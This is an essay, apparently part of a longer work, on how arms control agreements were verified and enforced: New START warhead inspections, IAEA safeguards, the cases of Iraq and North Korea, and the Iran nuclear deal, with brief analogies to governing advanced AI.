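The ABM Treaty ended without a dispute over cheating. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, saying the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002 and, unlike the radar, was open and legal, but Russia still lost the limit on American defences. It responded by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin cited the American withdrawal when he presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences.

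### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned an entire class of missiles. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. A ban is easier to check than a numerical limit because finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

Even so, satellites were not enough to verify compliance. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the two had similar first stages. The United States therefore stationed up to 30 monitors at the factory gate. They watched it day and night, measured large objects that came out and could X-ray missile canisters. Soviet monitors watched the gate of a missile plant in Magna, Utah. Other inspectors checked the first declarations,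 witnessed the destruction of missiles and visited declared sites at short notice.

For decades Moscow had dismissed on-site inspection as legalised spying. Early in 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at any place and any time. When Moscow signalled that it might accept, Washington backed away, because intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Both governments faced the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and settled on inspections of listed places only. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, while the ban on the missiles continued.

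### How New START counted warheads

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes its monitoring as less costly and complex than START I's. For example, the monitors at Votkinsk did not return. But inspectors could now check the actual number of warheads on a missile. Under START I, they had confirmed only that the number did not exceed the maximum for that type of missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

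Each side first reported its forces within 45 days of the treaty's start, then updated the figures every six months, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The updates gave the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, each side notified the other of changes, such as a missile going into storage or a bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 1,800 of these notifications in the first year. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a permanent serial number that inspectors could read and compare with the reported data.

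Each side could then carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure. A team landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base it wanted to inspect. Within another hour the host had to freeze the base, so that no missile could leave and nobody could start adding or removing warheads. The host then declared how many warheads were on each missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile to check.

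At a silo, the inspectors first confirmed the location with a satellite navigation receiver, which the host had supplied and they had tested on arrival in the country. They watched from within about 50 metres as the crew opened the lid and removed the front section of the missile, which carries the warheads. If the section went to a building, the inspectors followed it and searched the room beforehand. The crew could then prepare the section out of sight while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits.

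Each warhead travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it from heat as it falls through the atmosphere. The crew could cover each cone to hide its exact shape. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered cones from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the team could search the room again in case the crew had removed a cone. The inspectors learned how many cones there were but very little about what was inside. They did not need to know whether a cone held a real warhead, because the treaty counted every cone as a warhead.

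Some missiles also carried objects that the host said were not nuclear. It could prove this with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons. The host's escorts first measured the natural background at least 50 metres from the front section, then set a threshold by adding four times the square root of that count. If the background was 100 counts, the threshold was 100 + 4 × √100, or 140, and an object that produced 140 counts or fewer passed as non-nuclear. Random variation in such a count is about its square root, so a harmless object would almost never fail. The host used the detector only on objects it had declared non-nuclear, so inspectors never got a reading of a warhead.

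Arms control experts call this kind of arrangement managed access. The host can hide things from inspectors as long as they can still check what they came to check. New START applied the idea to inspection equipment too. Inspectors brought tape measures, torches and seals, but the host supplied and operated the camera. The host could also impound any device that might be able to do more than the inspection required.

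Checking one missile at a time can still deter cheating. Suppose a state with 500 missiles hid an extra warhead on 50 of them. If inspectors chose missiles at random, ten checks a year would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of the 50. If the state cheated on only ten missiles, the chance would fall to about 18%, but ten extra warheads would hardly matter against a limit of 1,550. A larger gap was that each bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many.

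Both countries used New START's inspections and notifications heavily. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) records that each carried out all 18 of its allowed inspections in 2011. By February 2023 they had conducted 328 inspections in total, nearly the maximum possible before the pandemic, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

### A forbidden missile and the end of the INF Treaty

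In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. It later identified the weapon as a cruise missile called the 9M729 and said that Russia had deployed it. The treaty let a state test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, alleged that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. By his account, each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

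Russia said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officers the launcher and canister, but the United States stayed away, arguing that a display on the ground could not prove the missile's range. The other NATO governments endorsed the American finding. Outsiders had little evidence for judging that finding because most of the intelligence stayed secret.

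Russia countered that American armed drones and the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests fell under the ban. Its most serious complaint concerned launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which resembled those that warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire them. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the American military fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family on land in California. The Pentagon said this launcher was configured differently from the ones in Romania. The test made Russia's worry more reasonable, though it did not show that the United States had broken the treaty.

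Compliance was one American motive, but Donald Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

### The end of New START

Washington and Moscow agreed to stop New START inspections when the pandemic began in 2020. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Moscow argued that Western sanctions and flight bans made it hard for its inspectors to travel. The State Department (2023) replied that Russia had been free to inspect American bases and had chosen not to. In January 2023 Washington formally accused Russia for the first time of breaching the treaty (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023).

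In February Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He cited American support for Ukraine and said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russia's nuclear bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped sending its own data in March and notifications in June. The two sides were still expected to announce missile tests under a separate 1988 agreement, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*.

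Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits anyway. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024. But it said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. Washington could not be sure without inspections or data.

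New START allowed only one extension, which Putin and Joe Biden used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American answer. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. A week later Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

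Either country could now add warheads to missiles that already have room for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if both added as many as they could. The United States could load bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to its submarines would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. Such a buildup would worry a rival but not disarm it, since both countries keep submarines at sea that could retaliate.

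### The Shenzhen talks

In October 2026, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on strategic weapons. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Putin was ready for talks but had received no reply to his proposals.

Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November to discuss nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were still no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with the United States alone or among all three countries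 (Kommersant, 2026).

China may have softened its position slightly. It has long argued that Washington and Moscow, which have more than 5,000 warheads each to its roughly 600, should make deep cuts before it joins any talks on limits. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. But Trump said that morning that Chinese officials had asked him to cut 2,000 American weapons in return for stopping their build-up, which he called "a hard thing". China may therefore still hold to its condition.

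### Did verification sustain the limits?

One explanation of this record is that verification worked while both sides wanted the limits. Another is that verification kept the limits in place. For much of the period, both sides wanted the limits and verification was in place, so the cases that help tell these explanations apart are those in which a state lost interest in a limit or inspections stopped.

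The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of a state losing interest in an agreement. Both sides could still check compliance in 2001, but the United States left because it wanted defences that the treaty banned. Similarly, the United States had detected that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty, but Moscow did not correct the violation until it wanted another agreement.

After New START inspections stopped in 2020, Russia did not add large numbers of warheads, according to the American assessment. This is good evidence that inspections alone did not sustain the limits, but it does not show that verification was unnecessary. The United States was still monitoring Russia by satellite, and a large Russian build-up might have provoked an American one. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that both countries had planned their new forces around the treaty's limits. Any Russian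 excess was probably small and would have been in warheads, which are hard to count by satellite.

The INF Treaty is harder to interpret. Russia developed the 9M729 after inspections had ended, which seems to support the second explanation. But inspectors had been allowed to visit only listed sites, and the factory they monitored permanently did not make the 9M729, so they might well have missed it even if inspections had continued. Russia's interest in the treaty was also fading. In 2007 Putin complained publicly that several of Russia's neighbours were building missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having.

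On balance, the first explanation fits the endings better. But a government's wish to keep a limit depends partly on whether it believes the other side is complying. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START "naive", arguing that Russia could not be trusted. Recent inspection results would have helped answer them, at least on warhead numbers.

The two countries could also limit only what they could verify. They began with silos because satellites could see them, and they could check the number of warheads on a missile only after they let inspectors in. The Federation of American Scientists considers mutual inspections implausible for now and suggests a new agreement that both sides would monitor by satellite, with some cooperation to make counting easier. That could work for launchers and bombers, much as it did in 1972. A limit on warheads would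 be much harder to check without the inspections that Russia refused in 2022.

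## Nuclear inspections in Iraq and North Korea

Under New START, inspectors counted weapons that both sides admitted to having. Inspectors have a harder job under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, because most of its members have promised to have no nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear powers take part voluntarily and open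 only selected facilities.

Iraq and North Korea both joined the treaty and broke it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for most of a decade without the inspectors noticing. Inspectors caught North Korea within months, but it built the bomb anyway. The American strategist Fred Iklé had warned about this second kind of failure in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of being caught deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In the first section's calculation, the strength of the deterrent was the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. The deterrent was weak for Iraq because it faced almost no chance of detection, and for North Korea because it had little to fear from the response.

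### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

A state without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. For each plant, inspectors then compare the amount that should be there with the amount they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure only 247 kg, the missing 3 kg may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. At a big plant, measurement error alone can hide the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg.

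Inspectors therefore don't rely on the books alone. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record whether anyone has moved the fuel.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it already has the factories and has practised with substitute materials.

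| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to make weapon parts. The two do not match for nuclear material already in metal form, because a state could finish the parts in ten days while the next inspection was still weeks away. The response window, the time between detecting a breakout and the point when a response would be too late, could then be very short or already over.

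### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, then began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Iraq's main method used huge electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but most experts considered it obsolete.

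IAEA inspectors meanwhile visited Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel. They found all of it, most recently in November 1990. Some of the secret work was going on in other buildings of the same complex, but routine inspections covered only places that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never demanded one at an undeclared site.

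After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. That June, a team saw trucks leaving a military site with parts of the electromagnets. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to drive the inspectors off, but the team photographed the trucks. Inspectors later seized documents on bomb design and destroyed the main facilities.

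Iraq admitted another plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun rushing to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb, hoping to remove the material between two inspections. Bombing stopped the work. So even the declared material was less secure than the inspectors' clean reports suggested.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

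The discovery led the IAEA to start a reform programme in 1993, which produced the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. The aim was to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can enter any building there at two hours' notice or less. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to look for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain long after workers have removed the equipment. As under New START, the host can use managed access to protect secrets the inspectors do not need.

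The Additional Protocol would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. It would have helped less with a secret plant in the desert, because inspectors need a reason to look there, usually a satellite picture or a tip from a defector. The protocol is also voluntary, and North Korea has never accepted it. By about 2021, according to the IAEA, it was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

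### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. The IAEA looked for nuclear activity. A separate UN commission, led by the former IAEA head Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

In less than four months the commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the permitted 150 km. Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles by the time the inspections stopped. The commission found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but Iraq could not document what had happened to all its old anthrax and nerve agent. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections his agency had found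 no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries.

The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later without the Council's authorisation. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons either.

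The inspectors had been right about the nuclear programme, and Washington had acted against a violation that did not exist. Iraq had made their findings easier to doubt by obstructing inspections for years. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering his weakness than about the American reaction. This resembles the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which a state that complies still has something to hide. The war also gave other governments a reason to refuse inspections, because Iraq had admitted the inspectors and been invaded anyway.

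### How sampling exposed North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. Its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, almost five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The country then declared a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was actually a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed to have separated it all in one operation in 1990.

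The inspectors took samples to test this claim. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in 14.35 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. After t years, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is

2^(t/14.35) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated, 10% after two years and 16% after three. Plutonium traces with clearly different ratios cannot all come from the same operation. The IAEA's analyses indicated that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times.

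The waste did not fit North Korea's declaration either. Plutonium and the waste from the same extraction should have matching compositions, but these samples did not. Blix's briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), compares them to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch meant there had to be undeclared plutonium matching the declared waste, and undeclared waste matching the declared plutonium. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea blamed errors in the IAEA's calculations and said its scientists had poured leftovers from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

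Waste was the obvious thing to look for because extracting plutonium produces so much of it. Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, while a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Two IAEA officials had visited one and been told it had a single storey, but earlier pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Workers had covered the other with earth and planted trees there.

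North Korea insisted that both places were military and refused to allow sampling. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection and the IAEA's board supported him. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted only "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

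### Paying for a freeze

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the small reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to work out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that they would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June to calm the crisis, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

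North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and extraction plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually to dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern power reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion, with a target date of 2003. The United States would arrange deliveries of fuel oil in the meantime, and both countries would move towards diplomatic relations. Inspectors would not see the suspected waste stores until much of the reactor project was complete, a delay of at least five years. Fischer explains that the United States could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production.

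The freeze kept North Korea from producing a lot of plutonium, though American critics complained that the country was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done. By Fischer's figures, the smaller of the two unfinished reactors, which North Korea never completed, could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Running from 1996 to 2002, it would have produced enough for 35 to 70.

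Pressure probably helped as well. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with playing an important part in North Korea's decision, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001).

By 2002 both sides were behind on their promises. Oil had often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. More seriously, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium, which the monitoring at Yongbyon was not designed to detect. American officials reported that their North Korean counterparts admitted this in October, but North Korea denied it. The consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served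 all but one day of the required notice in 1993.

### Sanctions and the Russian veto

North Korea extracted more plutonium, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. Five days later the Security Council unanimously banned trade with it in heavy weapons, nuclear equipment and luxury goods. Inspectors returned under a new deal in 2007, but North Korea threw them out in April 2009 and tested again the next month. It had carried out six tests by the end of 2017.

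The toughest sanctions, imposed in 2016 and 2017, banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86% in 2018. By then North Korea had nuclear weapons and had tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un negotiated in 2018 and 2019 but could not agree on how much of the nuclear programme the North would give up for how much sanctions relief.

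Russia voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea until 2022, when it and China vetoed one for the first time. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel of experts that had reported on violations since 2009. Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. By then, according to American and South Korean officials, North Korea was supplying Russia with shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions banned this trade, and the panel had been investigating it. The sanctions remain in force because repealing them also needs a Council vote, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

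The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009 and monitors it by satellite. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that workers had finished the outside of another extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in about six weeks (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). The country's main reactor is also running, and a newer one has been operating since April (Al Momento, *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear*, 2026, in Spanish). Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the country's nuclear status "absolute" and dismissed hopes of disarmament as "silly talk" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

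### Why detection was not enough

Iklé warned in 1961 that a state would not be deterred if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". North Korea did all three. It discouraged military action by threatening a war in which its artillery could have hit Seoul. It got around sanctions by transferring oil and coal between ships at sea and stealing cryptocurrency. It absorbed the remaining harm by making its population bear much of it.

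Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured state only rebuilds the forces it would have had without the agreement, the violator is no worse off when caught and may gain if it is not caught. He thought deterrence required a stronger response, which would cost the injured state more money and risk a faster arms race. In 1993 few NPT members had much reason to accept that expense and risk. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq, because the cheating did not threaten them.

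The IAEA cannot make up for this reluctance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the agency can only supply information, while the Security Council decides on sanctions or force. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, can veto such decisions. China and Russia at first shared the American interest in keeping North Korea from getting the bomb, but Russia came to value North Korean ammunition more. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would be even weaker against the United States or China, because either could veto the response to its own violation.

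### The states that stopped

Iraq and North Korea are famous partly because they are unusual. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 new states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine countries have them today (Knox and Squassoni 2021). In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 started a programme (two summaries of the paper differ) and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, so more than two-thirds of the 31 do not have nuclear weapons today.

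Safeguards do not account for all of this. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, before the NPT was in force. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the early treaty as lacking effective verification and notes that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all stayed outside it while they had active programmes. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes as their rivalry eased and civilians replaced military rulers. The two countries then agreed to inspect each other. South Africa gave up its bombs as the Cold War threat faded and white rule neared its end.

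In other cases inspection and pressure worked together. South Korea and Taiwan were both authoritarian states in the 1970s, and both depended on the United States for protection. When Washington discovered their nuclear weapons work, it threatened to withdraw support and they backed down. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up such work but tried again in the 1980s. Through close supervision, Washington stopped it again before it could build a bomb.

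Some statistical evidence supports this account. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear industry makes secret weapons work easier to discover and sanctions more painful. It attributes much of this effect to deliberate policy by governments that feared proliferation. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of sanctions mostly deters states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The states that start anyway have the least to lose, so sanctions tend to fail once imposed. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative similarly found that the non-proliferation system discourages states from starting a programme, but that states with existing programmes are less likely to reverse course.

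The reply to Iklé is therefore persuasive for most countries, but less so for the United States and China. Neither relies on a protector that could threaten to abandon it, and both already have advanced AI programmes.

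## The Iran nuclear deal

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, but it began building two uranium enrichment plants without telling the IAEA. An exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed the one at Fordow, inside a mountain, in 2009. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and American and European measures sharply reduced Iran's oil exports from 2012. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

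The deal probably contained the most intrusive verification that a non-liberal state had accepted through peacetime negotiation. Iraq let inspectors go further in the 1990s, but only after losing a war. The deal's limits on Iran's nuclear program took effect in January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019.

### Keeping Iran a year from a bomb

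The negotiators based the deal's limits on a target breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing the limits. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months. They wanted about a year, so that governments would have time to respond with sanctions or, if those failed, with force.

| What the deal covered | Limit or measure | Duration |
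|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Plutonium | No extraction from used fuel | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
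| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges by two-thirds, to 6,104, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The deal barred the 1,044 machines at Fordow from enriching uranium, which left 5,060 that could.

A rough calculation shows why that number gives about a year. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, a plant needs roughly 5,400 units to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment, the amount the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. If an IR-1 does about 0.9 units a year, then

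breakout time ≈ 5,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2 years

Starting with low-enriched uranium shortens the time needed to enrich enough for a bomb, because nearly three-quarters of the work goes into getting from natural uranium to 3.67%. The permitted 300 kg would supply about a quarter of the material for a bomb and cut the total time to just under a year. Before the deal Iran had about ten tonnes, from which the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough for a bomb in about four months, so a cap on centrifuges would have achieved little without a cap on the stock. The deal also restricted newer centrifuges to small-scale testing, since each can do several times the work of an IR-1.

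Breakout time does not include the months Iran would need to turn weapons-grade uranium into a working weapon. It also assumes Iran would cheat at its declared plants, where inspectors were watching.

Negotiators could set a cap on compute in a similar way, by estimating how long a state would need to get from the cap to a dangerous model. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the work needed to enrich uranium is fixed by physics. A cap that initially kept a state a year away from a dangerous model might later keep it only a few months away.

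### From the mine to the workshop

Iran could have avoided the limits by building a secret plant, but the plant would have needed uranium and centrifuges, so the deal let inspectors follow both from the start of the supply chain. They tracked all uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or imported, and monitored rotors and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to make. They monitored stored centrifuges continuously and could visit the enrichment plant daily. Instruments measured enrichment levels as the gas flowed, and electronic seals transmitted their condition. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites.

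To supply a secret plant, Iran would have needed a secret source of uranium, a secret factory to turn it into gas and a secret centrifuge workshop. If inspectors or spies had an independent 30% chance of finding each one in a given year, they would have a 66% chance of finding at least one that year (1 − 0.7³).

Iran could still object to a visit, particularly at a military site. It then had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could together require a visit even if Iran, Russia and China all opposed it.

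Critics said 24 days would be enough to clean up a site. In 2003 Iran refurbished a workshop called Kalaye Electric while keeping inspectors from taking samples there for months, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. The critics' objection was stronger for sites used for computer modelling or testing conventional explosives, which might contain no uranium.

### Reversing the veto

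The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set out a procedure known as snapback, which reversed the usual effect of a veto. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. A single Western veto could therefore restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not block their return.

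Before going to the Security Council, the complaining state had to try to settle the dispute with the other parties, which could take 35 days. The whole process could take a little over two months, well within the intended breakout time of a year. It was meant to make the response to a violation more certain than it had been for North Korea.

Snapback was less suited to small violations, because it restored all the UN sanctions at once and Iran had announced that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. Snapback also did not help Iran against an American breach. Iran could complain to the commission and even notify the Council, but the only penalty available there was sanctions on Iran, so its only real remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the deal.

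### The United States leaves

From 2016 to 2018 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose slightly above the limit, and each time Iran sent the excess abroad.

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. His main complaints were that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited documents about Iran's past weapons work, which Israel had taken from a warehouse in Tehran.

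The other parties stayed in the deal, but European governments could not protect companies that traded with Iran from American penalties. Banks and oil companies that needed dollars had to comply with American sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to abandon them step by step.

| Date | Iran's step |
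|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Stopped observing the limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to centrifuge workshops |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60%, after sabotage at Natanz |

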